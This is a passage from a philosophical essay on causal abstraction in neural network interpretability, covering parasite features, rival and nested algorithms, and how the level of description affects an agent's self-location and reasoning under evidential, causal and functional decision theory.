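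Their other use of the toy network is more convincing. If we describe h1 and h2 by their sum and difference, the network computes x − x + x, which has three copies of the input, two of which cancel out. Swapping the first copy gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5, so under this description the sum of h1 and h2 is a real copy of the input. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, but they doubt that the same reply works for GPT-2, because it would require pairs of cancelling variables in nearly every block between two parts of the model that communicate. The result with random weights supports their doubt, since it suggests that such pairs exist whether or not training produced them.

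Wu and colleagues also regard a score of 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They rightly warn that the measure of preference can mislead, because a fall in the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50%. But GPT-2 usually favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and a reduction of 46.7% would lower those odds to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one of several components that contribute to the answer.

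The objection is stronger against a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues made a model give Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The matching algorithm then only has to return the other run's answer, and an algorithm that does this fits any model that gives the right answers.

### A gender neuron that does nothing

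In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a wider class of false matches that doesn't depend on ignored directions. They begin with a language model that correctly produces "is" for singular subjects and "are" for plural ones. They then copy the model and add a neuron that is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the copy behaves exactly like the original.

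Now consider an absurd algorithm that outputs "is" after a masculine subject and "are" after a feminine one. Let g be the gender neuron and n the model's position along the direction that controls the verb, where −1 leads to "is" and +1 to "are". We re-describe them with a = g and b = n − g. This map is linear and reversible, since n = a + b. We then swap a between two sentences with singular subjects:

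| | g | n | a | b | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | is |
| "The woman next to the counter" | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | is |
| Man, with the woman's a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | are |
| Woman, with the man's a | −1 | −3 | −1 | −2 | is |

Both swaps give the verb that the absurd algorithm predicts. The variable a equals the gender neuron, which affects nothing, but changing a while keeping b fixed also changes n. Sutter and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature.

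In this example, we can detect the problem without any swaps, because the model outputs "is" after "the woman" and the algorithm outputs "are". Comparing outputs also exposed the false matches with untrained networks.

### How a linear map makes the connection

The general construction forms a parasite feature by joining two directions that are causally independent in the network. The discriminative direction separates the hidden states into two clusters according to some feature of the input. The steering direction controls the output, so that states far enough one way along it lead to one output and states far enough the other way lead to the opposite output.

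Sutter and colleagues prove that if the clusters are tight enough, some invertible linear map makes the combination pass every swap. The map reads the difference between two states along the discriminative direction, multiplies it by a factor k, and moves the state that far along the steering direction. The factor has to meet two requirements:

- It must be large enough that a swap between the clusters always takes the state past the threshold for the other output.
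- It must be small enough that a swap within a cluster never takes a state across a threshold.

Suppose that the masculine and feminine clusters are at least 2 apart along g, that readings within a cluster differ by at most 0.1, and that the verb is reliable once n is below −0.5 or above 0.5. Moving a state from −1 to beyond 0.5 requires a shift of 1.5, so k must be more than 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. A swap within a cluster must shift n by less than 0.5, so k must be less than 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The map in the table has k = 1. In general, k exists if

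(M + T) / (2D) < G / S

M is the largest distance of any state from zero along the steering direction, and D is the smallest such distance along the discriminative direction. T is the steering threshold, G is the smallest gap between a state and a steering threshold, and S is the largest spread within a cluster. The two directions may be at right angles and the features unrelated. The proof shows only that swaps within a cluster leave the output unchanged, so these swaps match the algorithm only if the network gives the algorithm's answers on ordinary runs.

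A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, which constrains k. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions, including that D is greater than M + T. The gender neuron doesn't meet this condition at ±1, but it would at ±2. Restricting the maps to rotations therefore excludes some parasite features but not all. The sum of h1 and h2 in the copying network is a false match even under a rotation.

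### Experiments on grammar and addition

Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations to search trained models for parasite features. Each map rotates the whole hidden state, then applies a linear map to just two of the new coordinates. The swap changes one of the two resulting coordinates.

Sutter and colleagues first tried the rule that gender decides the verb's number in Pythia-1b, a billion-parameter model that has learned normal agreement. The more flexible maps controlled the verb strongly in many layers, and better than rotations did. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best flexible map raised the odds of the target verb by a factor of about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. But in GPT2-Medium, rotations did as well as the flexible maps, with a factor of about 13. They leave open whether the rotations had found parasite features too.

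The addition task is more troubling because researchers had seriously proposed the algorithm. To add two-digit numbers, it adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and adds an extra ten to the answer if the ones digits sum to more than 9. The carry variable records whether this happens. For 27 + 64, the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. If we replace that carry with the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, the answer should become 81.

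Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of these sums right, so comparing its ordinary answers with the algorithm's reveals no problem. Rotations had failed to find the carry variable in the model, but the more flexible maps found a good match. A researcher could easily conclude that the model does represent the carry and that rotations were too limited to find it.

To see how the match worked, the researchers moved states around the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how the model's answer changed. Sums with and without a carry formed two separate clusters, but both lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. The answer rose or fell by 10 only when they moved a state at right angles to the line between the clusters. In the same test on ordinary subject-verb agreement, each cluster lay in the region that produced its own verb form.

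They then removed the whole plane from the model's state and let it finish the sums. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes instead gave an average accuracy of 99.12% over ten trials, with a variation of 0.13 points. The drop is slightly larger than expected from removing random planes, but tiny for a variable that is supposed to determine the tens digit. A carry occurs for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits, so a model that stopped carrying would get nearly half its sums wrong if all pairs were equally common.

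The researchers also trained maps that used the carry to change the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. All of these maps reached at least 96.6%. Nobody would propose that Llama adds 7 to the answer whenever the ones digits carry, so the success with 10 is poor evidence that it uses the carry to add 10. Llama may still represent the carry elsewhere, perhaps non-linearly.

### What it takes for a network to use a variable

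Sutter and colleagues conclude that a variable must pass the swap test to be faithful to the network's own computation, but that passing is not enough. The permissive view that Geiger and colleagues favour would still count the match with the carry algorithm as a true implementation. Sutter and colleagues object that a criterion which accepts nearly any pair of suitable directions is too indiscriminate. The dispute is partly about what implementation means. Parasite features qualify if it means that we can control the system through the algorithm's variables, but we need a further condition if the system must itself use those variables.

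Sutter and colleagues offer two conditions that they think usually show two directions are independent. One is that the directions concern unrelated features of the training data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number. This condition relies on our expectations about what a competent model would do, and a model trained on unusual text might have learned to connect the two features. It also doesn't help with the carry, because the carry is supposed to affect the tens digit.

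Their other condition is that moving along the discriminative direction doesn't affect the boundary set by the steering direction. This is a condition on the network itself, but we must first decide what the two directions are. In the copying network, h1 and h2 are independent, but their sum both separates the inputs and steers the output. Requiring right angles doesn't settle the choice of directions either. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* explains that we can stretch the space of a language model's final states and adjust the word vectors to compensate, without changing any prediction. Directions at right angles before the stretch may not be at right angles afterwards.

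The map of Llama's answers suggests a test that doesn't depend on angles. We swap the whole plane instead of one coordinate, which puts the state where ordinary runs with the other value would put it. If the network uses the variable there, the output should change. The copying network fails this test because swapping h1 and h2 together leaves the output at 1, and the gender example fails because swapping g and n together leaves the verb at "is". The carry clusters also fail, because they lie in a region where the answer doesn't change. But the result depends on how much we swap, since swapping an entire layer transfers everything.

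Removing a variable to see whether the network needs it has a similar weakness. If we set the sum of h1 and h2 to zero in the copying network while keeping their difference, the input 5 gives the values 2.5, −2.5 and 5, and the output falls to 0. The false variable looks essential because removing it activated the dormant unit. If we remove both h1 and h2, the output stays at 5. Sutter and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the whole plane. They acknowledge, however, that a model can compensate for a missing part, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that it never used the plane.

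If an agent required its copies to use the variables of its algorithm, it would no longer count the lamp box as a copy, because the lamp doesn't affect any answer. But if it tested for use by removing one part at a time, it could miss a real copy that had a backup for every part.

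## Many levels and rival algorithms that fit the same network

Even if we could remove every false match, so that each remaining algorithm described something the network really does, we would still have many algorithms. Some are the same algorithm in more or less detail. Others differ on what the network computes on the way to its answer, and none of these is a simplified version of another.

### Four circuits in one network

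To leave a variable out of a causal model, we link its parents directly to its children, a step that Geiger and colleagues call marginalization. If we leave B1 out of the equality circuit, C has to compare A1 with A2 itself and then check the result against B2. We can also leave out B2, or both, which makes four algorithms in all. Each is an exact abstraction of the thirteen-unit network. The table tries one intervention on each, starting from the inputs 1, 1, 1, 0:

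| Algorithm | C depends on | Intervention | Network's output | C in network and algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full circuit | B1, B2 | B1 set to 0, B2 set to 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Without B1 | A1, A2, B2 | B2 set to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Without B2 | B1, A3, A4 | B1 set to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Without both | A1 to A4 | A4 set to 1 | 0 | 1 |

The network gives C = 1 exactly when p equals q, where p is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it differs, and q is defined the same way for the other pair. We have already used this fact to prove the match for the full circuit. In the circuit without B1, we never overwrite the first two hidden units, so p always reflects A1 and A2, and C is 1 exactly when their comparison agrees with B2. The circuit without B2 works the same way with the pairs exchanged. In the circuit without B1 or B2, we can change only the inputs and C, and the network gives the correct output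 for all sixteen inputs. As before, we may set B1 and B2 only with states that the network reaches on zeros and ones.

Of the four levels, the full circuit has the most detail and the table of sixteen answers the least, but neither of the two in the middle is a coarser version of the other, as long as we match each input with itself. We could also define other levels by giving B1 three values, because the two units behind it have three reachable states. When the inputs differ, these units also record which one is larger. Each comparison can then be missing, two-valued or three-valued, which makes nine exact abstractions before we keep anything from the second hidden layer.

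This happens with any network, because exact transformations compose. Suppose τ₁ and ω₁ take a low-level model L exactly to a middle model M, and τ₂ and ω₂ take M exactly to H. Then for every intervention i that both steps cover,

τ₂(τ₁(Run(L_i))) = τ₂(Run(M_ω₁(i))) = Run(H_ω₂(ω₁(i)))

If an algorithm passes the test, every exact abstraction of it passes too. Approximate abstractions may not, because the errors from the two steps can add up to too much even if each is acceptable.

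Nested algorithms don't contradict each other. Geiger and colleagues hold that part of a system can represent something because of its role in an algorithm the system runs. The two units behind B2 carry information about whether the second pair matches, the network uses that information, and we can make the information wrong by overwriting the units. These are the usual conditions for representing a fact, so the units represent that the second pair matches. The circuit without B2 leaves out the variable with that content, but this doesn't imply that the network lacks one.

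### The same algorithm at some level

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, generalize this into an argument against a unique answer. They define an interpretation as an algorithm stated over a chosen set of variables. A network's own computation is always a valid interpretation of it, though not a useful one. At the other extreme, a single variable that computes the output directly from the input is also always valid. Other choices of variables can give further interpretations, so we have to fix a level before we can speak of a network's one interpretation.

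It is hard to define when two networks run the same algorithm without choosing a level. Sun and Toneva prove that if we only require a match at some level, the definition reduces to having the same outputs, because any two networks with the same outputs match at the level that contains only input and output. Requiring a match at every level would be far too strict, since the network's own arithmetic is one of the levels.

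One of the theorem's two further parts combines any two systems with the same outputs into a third that has both as abstractions. The third system runs the two side by side and averages their outputs. We can try this with the equality circuit and its rival, which compares A1 with A3 and A2 with A4. On the inputs 1, 1, 0, 0, both output 1, so their average is also 1. If we hold the equality circuit's first comparison at 0, its half of the combined system outputs 0, the rival's half still outputs 1, and the average is 0.5. The equality circuit alone would output 0, so it no longer matches the combined system if C stands for the final average. It does match if C stands for the output of its own half, but then the example is less surprising, because the combined system simply contains both algorithms in separate parts.

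The remaining part is that a reversible translation connects any two systems with the same outputs if each has a variable that affects nothing. The proof uses the fact that a single real number can encode a list of real numbers, so each system's idle variable can store the other system's entire state. Chalmers's input memory did much the same for his automata.

Fixing the number of variables and the number of values each can take removes the nested entries from our list but not the rivals. The equality circuit and its rival both have four binary inputs, two binary comparisons and one binary output, so we can't use those numbers to choose between them.

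### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. They call this interpretive equivalence, and they estimate it without writing down either algorithm:

1. For each of the two models, make a variant by changing parts that don't matter to its behaviour.
2. Check whether the model's hidden states are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Closeness here means how well a linear map can turn one set of states into the other.
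3. Repeat this many times. If the two models share an interpretation, a model's own variant should be closer only about half the time, and the score is 1. If its own variant is always closer, the score is 0.

They tried this on six hand-written algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of the algorithms sort the list first, and the other two look for duplicates. For each algorithm they produced 100 transformers with different architectures and weights. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the two groups.

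They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of naming the person who receives something. Earlier research found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Pairs of models from the same family scored 0.73 or 0.92 on average, depending on the family, and pairs from different families scored 0.13.

This would suit an agent that can't write down its own algorithm but can compare its network with another machine's. However, we still have to choose a level in the first step, when we produce variants. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the level of the comparison depends entirely on which changes we make. If we allow only changes that leave B1 and B2 intact, we compare at the level of the full circuit. If we allow any change that preserves the outputs, we compare at the level of the table. We also can't tell from a score of 0.43 whether two ways of sorting are one algorithm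 or two.

### Listing every explanation of a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* searches for rival explanations by brute force. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network is small enough for them to enumerate candidate explanations on a scale that would be infeasible in a language model.

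In one search, the researchers started from the network, listing every sub-network and running each with the rest removed. If a sub-network still got every answer right, they tried to read its units as logic gates such as AND and OR. For each unit, they chose a boundary in its activation and counted values on one side as 1 and values on the other as 0. A reading passed if the value of each gate followed from the values of the gates before it. They found 85 working sub-networks with an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 in total.

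In the other search, the researchers started with an algorithm, a logical formula for XOR, and looked for units that matched the formula's intermediate gates with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 1. They tried only two formulas on this network, and both fitted, in a total of 159 different ways.

Larger networks made the problem worse:

| Units per hidden layer | Median number of readings, starting from the network | Median number of matches, starting from algorithms |
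|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

These medians exclude networks in which a search found nothing. The search that started from algorithms found exactly one match in fewer than 2% of the trained networks, and the search that started from the network found exactly one reading in none of them.

Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations that fit it. The researchers had expected this, since a network that computes more gates should have fewer spare units for each one. But the decline stopped being significant after four gates. Training to a much lower error reduced the number of matching algorithms only modestly, and even random networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations.

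The researchers couldn't repeat the full search on large networks, but they trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and searched its last few layers, finding 3,209 working sub-networks. If the earlier layers contain even one working sub-network, the whole network has at least that many.

### Where the large numbers come from

The search that produced the figure of 45,543 never swaps internal values, so it accepts interpretations that differ only in situations that never arise. We therefore shouldn't treat that figure as the number of algorithms that pass a test of causal abstraction.

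The researchers list all 24 readings of one sub-network from a similar XOR network. In some of them, a unit in the second hidden layer receives the NAND of the inputs, which is 1 unless both inputs are 1, and their NOR, which is 1 only if both are 0. In one reading, this unit is an OR gate, while in another it copies NAND and ignores NOR. The two readings would differ only if NAND were 0 and NOR were 1, which is impossible because both inputs would have to be 1 and 0 at once. If we ignore differences of this kind, the 24 readings reduce to six.

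An intervention could distinguish OR from copying by forcing the impossible combination. The two inputs that always agree raised the same question of whether to allow such interventions. If we count only states that the network reaches by itself, both readings fit equally well.

The six that are left differ in where they put the boundaries. The same unit has three levels of activation, depending on the inputs:

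| Inputs | Activation | Reading with boundary 0.777 | Reading with boundary 0.987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | Below 0.777 | 0 | 0 |
| Both 0 | Between 0.777 and 0.987 | 1 | 0 |
| One of each | Above 0.987 | 1 | 1 |

With the lower boundary, the unit indicates whether at least one input is 0. With the higher boundary, it indicates whether exactly one input is 1, which is already the answer to the whole task. These two descriptions are rivals, since neither column can be worked out from the other, but both can be worked out from a variable with three values, one for each row. Some of the rivalry therefore disappears once we permit a finer description. The search couldn't find this variable because it allowed only gates with two values.

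The search that starts from algorithms is stricter because it swaps values, and it found far fewer rivals. In the researchers' basic setup, with three units in each hidden layer and one gate to learn, an average of 2.7 algorithms fitted each network, in about ten ways altogether. In the XOR network with the list of readings, four of 56 formulas fitted. Two use the same units and differ only in which activations count as 1. The other two differ from each other in the same way and use an additional unit in the second hidden layer.

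Even this search is fairly lenient, because its score is based on swapping one variable at a time, and two binary inputs allow only sixteen swaps per variable. A test that also swapped several variables together might exclude more algorithms. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* acknowledges that the score doesn't fully implement causal abstraction. I would therefore treat the counts as evidence that current tests don't single out one algorithm, but as poor evidence of how many a network runs.

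### Grouping states and labelling them

Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir distinguish two kinds of computational indeterminacy, which help to sort these cases. The first concerns how we group physical states into abstract ones, as when we move the boundary from 0.777 to 0.987. The second concerns what the abstract states stand for once we have grouped them, as when we swap the labels 0 and 1 without changing the grouping.

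How we label a system's states can change which function we say it computes. Suppose we swap 0 and 1 everywhere in the equality circuit, including the inputs and the output. Each gate used to give 1 if its two inputs were equal, and it now gives 1 if they differ. The circuit's output used to be 1 if both pairs matched or neither did, and it is now 1 if exactly one pair matches, although nothing physical has changed. Both descriptions are correct unless something beyond the causal model, such as what the system is for, fixes the labels.

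Relabeling is harmless in causal abstraction because we can undo it, it doesn't mix variables, and it leaves every intervention with a simple counterpart. Grouping, by contrast, discards information. If one grouping merges some of the groups in another, the two give nested levels. If the groupings cut across each other, as they do in the table, they give rival algorithms.

The distinction doesn't cover every case. Two units in the first hidden layer of the XOR network both record whether at least one input is 1, and the same formula fits with either one. The two fits have the same grouping and labels and differ only in location.

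### Whether there has to be a single answer

One reply is to accept several explanations of the same network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* points out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. If we want to predict and control a network, any explanation that lets us do this might be enough.

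*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defends a version of this view. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which researchers using standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper treats an explanation as a simplified model for answering a chosen range of causal questions, and recommends checking whether those questions are enough to determine the explanation.

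It also distinguishes two reasons why they may not. The first is underspecification, where many explanations fit the same data. This mainly affects methods that only observe a network, and the remedy is to restrict the explanations we allow. The second is overdetermination, where the network has several mechanisms that would each be enough to produce the behaviour. This mainly affects methods that intervene, and the remedy is to ask more varied questions, usually through more targeted interventions.

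Better interventions could help us choose between some of the XOR readings, but not between the four circuits, because each circuit gives the right answer to every question about the variables it contains. To choose one, we would have to decide which questions we care about.

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) want researchers to state exactly what quantity a claim is about, which interventions it covers, and which explanations the evidence can't distinguish. The evidence then supports a class of explanations rather than a single one. The authors compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

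If we can change only the inputs of the thirteen-unit network, the class includes the equality circuit, its rival and the table of answers. If we can also overwrite groups of hidden units, the class no longer includes the rival, because no unit compares A1 with A3. It still includes all four nested circuits.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, call on researchers to list the assumptions that turn a test result into a causal claim. The two they name for causal abstraction are that the correspondence between network and algorithm holds under intervention and that the search found a real match rather than a statistical accident. None of the ten interpretability papers they read had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. They report no such section in another 30 papers either, but the coders saw only titles and abstracts, so they couldn't tell what the rest of each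 paper states.

Such disclosure would make it easier to catch false matches. It wouldn't select a level, because all four circuits satisfy both assumptions.

### Which differences matter for finding oneself

An agent looking for copies of itself finds the same machines whichever value it calls 1, as long as it allows for renaming.

Finding one algorithm in several locations is also harmless if the agent only wants to know whether a given machine runs it. But if the agent counted every match as a separate copy, the XOR network would count as two copies just because two of its units carry the same information, and a larger network with more spare units might count as thousands.

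Rival algorithms are a more serious problem. The agent's own network passes the test for both algorithms, but another machine may pass for only one, so the two searches can return overlapping sets of machines, neither of which contains the other. The agent may be able to reduce this problem by testing more thoroughly or by finding a finer algorithm that covers both rivals, such as the one with the three-valued variable.

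A scientist can use all of the nested levels without trouble. For self-location, though, I think they are the harder problem to resolve, because each level is a true description and no further experiment will rule any of them out. Suppose the agent's network runs the equality circuit, and the agent finds a machine that has a part for B2 but none for B1. The machine runs the circuit without B1 and the circuit without both, but not the full circuit or the circuit without B2, so it is a copy of the agent at only two of the four levels.

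## What the choice of level changes in self-location and decision

An agent that finds a machine with a part for B2 but none for B1 has found a copy of itself at some levels but not at others. The level at which it looks for copies therefore affects what it should expect to happen to it next and, under some decision theories, what it should do.

### Six machines

Suppose an agent is certain of one physical hypothesis and knows it in full detail. The world contains six machines that do the equality task with coloured objects, where 1 stands for red and 0 for blue:

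- Three chips run a neural network with exactly the same weights.
- A fourth chip runs that network with slightly rounded weights. The rounding changes none of its answers, unlike the rounding of −0.99 to −1 that ruined the thirteen-unit network.
- A fifth chip runs a network that someone trained separately. Its weights are quite different, but it carries out the same equality algorithm.
- The sixth machine looks up its answers in a table of sixteen.

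The agent's network has the weights on the first three chips. All six machines have had the same inputs so far. Next, the separately trained network and the table will get four red objects, and the other four machines will get four blue ones. The agent wants to know how likely it is to see red. A circuit this small can't think about that question, so the equality task stands in for whatever a real agent's thinking consists of.

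| Level at which the agent states its algorithm | Machines that run it | Machines among them about to see red | Chance of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | The three exact copies | 0 | 0/3 |
| Weights, with a tolerance | The same and the rounded copy | 0 | 0/4 |
| Equality algorithm | The same and the separately trained network | 1 | 1/5 |
| Input-output behaviour | All six | 2 | 2/6 |

A ticket that pays $30 if the agent sees red is worth nothing to it in the first two rows, $6 in the third and $10 in the last. The agent has the same physical knowledge in every row, and each list of machines is correct for its level.

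The agent cannot work out which of the six machines it is by reading a report of its own weights, because the report is one more input and all six have had the same inputs. If the exact copies have received a file headed "your weights", the table has received the same file, and for the table the heading is false. The agent can use the file to rule out the table only if it already assumes that the file describes the machine it is. If the machines could inspect themselves and got different readings, their inputs would differ and the agent could narrow down which one it is.

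### Without equal weights

The fractions assume that each machine is one location and that the agent is equally likely to be at any location that counts. Causal abstraction does not imply this. If we give the separately trained network four times the weight of any other machine, perhaps because four chips run it in parallel, the chance of red is 4/8 at the level of the algorithm and 5/9 at the level of behaviour. If we instead count every match inside a machine as a separate copy, and the separately trained network contains ten matches while each of the others contains one, the chance at the level of the algorithm is 10/14. We could also give more weight to locations that shorter descriptions can pick out.

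The first two rows stay at zero under all these schemes. As long as every machine that counts has some weight, red is impossible at the two finer levels and possible at the two coarser ones. Even if an agent refused to assign probabilities to its own location, the level would still determine whether it should regard seeing red as possible.

The agent could also spread its confidence over the levels. If it gives each of the four a probability of 1/4, the chance of red is 2/15, or about 0.13. But if it treats the two kinds of matching by weights as one level and gives each of the resulting three levels a probability of 1/3, the chance is 8/45, or about 0.18. So the answer depends on how the agent lists the levels, and a network has many more than four. Averaging also makes sense only if one level is in fact right and the agent doesn't know which.

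### Buttons and bridges

Both standard decision theories require the agent to know where it is. Under evidential decision theory, an agent takes the action that it would be best to learn it had taken, and under causal decision theory, it takes the action with the best effects. Either way, it has to work out how likely each possible world is, given its observations. A world is consistent with those observations only if it contains the agent making them. Checking this requires a bridge hypothesis, so Bensinger's problem comes up before the agent can compare actions under either theory.

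For example, suppose one of the exact copies (a network) and the table are in separate rooms, each with a button. They have the same goals and always act alike. The network's button produces a gain of 1, and the table's produces a loss of 50. The agent knows it is the network unless the table counts as a copy, in which case it is equally likely to be either.

| | Expected result of pressing if the table counts | If it doesn't |
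|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | −24.5 | 1 |
| Evidential decision theory | −49 | −49 |

Under causal decision theory, the agent considers only the button it might be pressing, so it presses if the table doesn't count and refrains if it does. Under evidential decision theory, pressing is a sign that the other machine presses too, so the agent refrains whether or not the table counts.

Evidential decision theory avoids the problem only because both machines are in the same world. Suppose instead that there are two possible worlds, equally likely beforehand, one containing only the network and its button and the other only the table and its button. If the table counts as the agent, pressing has an expected result of −24.5 under both theories. If it doesn't, the agent can infer from its own existence that it isn't in the table's world, so it presses with confidence. Under both theories,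 whether the agent risks a loss of 50 therefore depends on whether a lookup table is a copy of it.

One reason to suspect that claims about what counts as a copy are neither true nor false is that it is hard to see what would test them. The table and the network would give the same answer if we asked whether they were the agent. Causal abstraction weakens this suspicion, because we can overwrite B1 in the network and there is nothing to overwrite in the table. But this only shows that they differ at the level of the circuit, not whether that difference stops the table from being the agent.

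If there is no fact about which level is correct, there may be no fact about whether to press the button under a theory that depends on the level. Some people might accept that, because an agent's goals and starting probabilities also have no justification outside the agent. But most people who disagree about whether to press the button don't think they are expressing a preference about levels.

One could instead judge whether a machine is a copy of the agent by how closely its outputs correlate with the agent's. This test is practical, but it ignores how the machine computes its outputs. Merge sort repeatedly combines short sorted lists into longer ones, while insertion sort puts one item at a time into its place. They return the same result for every list, so they would count as copies of each other. That may be acceptable if the agent wants to know which outputs correlate with its own,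 but it is less plausible if the agent wants to know which experiences it might have.

An agent can also make decisions without asking where it is. In one variant of evidential decision theory, it reasons as if it were an extra, non-physical copy that exists in every possible world, and considers what each of its choices would indicate about the physical machines there. It never needs to decide whether the table is a copy, but it also can't learn anything from the fact that it exists. In the case with two worlds, it would refrain from pressing even if the second world obviously contained nothing like it, as long as the bad result there depended on a button being pressed.

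### Choosing the output of a function

Functional decision theory, which Levinstein and Soares defend, relies on shared computation more directly. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, have the agent ask which output of its decision function would have the best results. Their first example is a dilemma with a psychological twin. An agent and her twin, in separate rooms, each choose to cooperate or defect:

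| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The agent gets $1,000 more by defecting, whatever her twin does, so under causal decision theory she defects. Her twin also defects, and each gets $1,000. Under functional decision theory, the agent reasons that she and her twin are computing the same function, so if that function outputs "cooperate", they both cooperate and each gets $1,000,000.

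Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. The behaviour of two systems subjunctively depends on a function if both are computing it, even if no cause connects them. This can also be true of an agent and an accurate model that someone uses to predict her choice. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048 although they may differ in design. By contrast, if two calculators are both pink by coincidence, changing the colour of one wouldn't change the colour of the other.

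Calculators of different designs may use different algorithms for addition, but they all compute the same function from inputs to outputs, so this comparison places the relevant level at that function. By that standard, all six machines compute the agent's function, and an agent in the twin dilemma should cooperate with any of them, including the table. In the two-button case, the agent should refrain from pressing whether or not it regards the table as itself, because both machines will press if its function outputs "press".

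This suggests that an agent might need different levels for different purposes. It needs to know which outputs will change with its own in order to decide, and which machines could be having its experiences in order to know whether it might see red. The table may not be one of those machines. Functional decision theory offers an answer only for decisions.

Even for decisions, "the same function" can refer to more than one level. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* represents a decision algorithm as a function that takes a situation and an option and returns the option's expected value, setting aside the possibility that different algorithms compute the same function. But this function contains more detail than the agent's choices do. An agent that values two options at 10 and 5 makes the same choice as one that values them at 3 and 2, although the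 two compute different functions. Such a twin would matter to the agent's decision, but it would count as computing the same function only if we compared choices and ignored the values.

### How similar the other system has to be

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* presents a related difficulty using Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if she expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty if she expects the agent to take a visible $1,000 as well. The predictor has left by the time the agent chooses. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a reliable predictor contains a model of the agent's decision function, so the agent should take only the closed box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only the closed box yields $990,000 on average, compared with $11,000 for taking both.

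MacAskill replies that a predictor needn't model anyone's reasoning. The predictor might only know that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Such a predictor isn't running anything like the agent's algorithm, so functional decision theory seems to treat her success as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes.

He then imagines a series of cases that runs from a simple physical process to a full simulation of the agent, with a tiny change at each step. Somewhere in the series, the recommendation has to switch from taking two boxes to taking one, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could make that difference.

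With approximate abstraction, we could measure how far each process in the series is from the agent's algorithm, but we would again have to choose how much error to allow before a process no longer counts as running it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without eliminating it, so the theory might treat dependence as a matter of degree. If a twin's function matched the agent's with probability p, and the twin made the same choice when the functions matched and the opposite choice when they didn't, cooperating would be better whenever p was above 0.5005. A precise cut-off for similarity would then hardly matter. But the nationality case would still be a problem, because the predictor's success there doesn't come from an imperfect copy of the agent's function.

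### Two calculators and a minus sign

MacAskill's deeper objection is that there is no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. His example is a foreign calculator that is identical to an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator adds and then negates the result. But if people in the foreign country use the sign to mark positive numbers, both calculators simply add. He concludes that the algorithm a calculator runs depends on how someone interprets its display.

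We can put this in terms of causal abstraction. The candidate algorithm has two inputs and an output equal to their sum:

| | Algorithm | Ordinary display | Foreign display | Foreign display with signs swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 | 5 | 5 | −5 | 5 |
| 2 + 3, with the stored 2 overwritten by 4 | 7 | 7 | −7 | 7 |
| 2 + (−7) | −5 | −5 | 5 | −5 |

The foreign calculator passes every time if we may translate its output by swapping the sign, but it fails even without an intervention if we have to take the displayed numbers at face value. With the same freedom to translate, the ordinary calculator also passes as a machine that adds and reverses the sign.

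Limiting the translations to simple ones doesn't help, because swapping the sign is linear, reversible and involves only one variable. Established practice doesn't provide a rule either. In their theorem, Sutter and colleagues leave the inputs as they are and take the network's most probable output as its answer. Geiger and colleagues do translate the output of their thirteen-unit network, reading zero or less as C = 1. In their discussion of representation, they assume for simplicity that a system's inputs and outputs already have meanings and ask how the parts in between get theirs. MacAskill's example concerns the meanings of the inputs and outputs, which they assume.

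However, the sign matters less for a decision than he suggests. Suppose the agent's twin works like the foreign calculator, so that it physically defects whenever she cooperates and cooperates whenever she defects. We can describe the twin as computing the same function in another notation or as computing the opposite function. Either way, the agent gets nothing if she cooperates and $1,001,000 if she defects, so she should defect. To decide, she needs the rule that connects her output to the twin's physical act, and both descriptions include it. If functional decision theory covers systems whose outputs follow from the agent's function by a known rule, we can apply it without settling whether the two functions are really the same.

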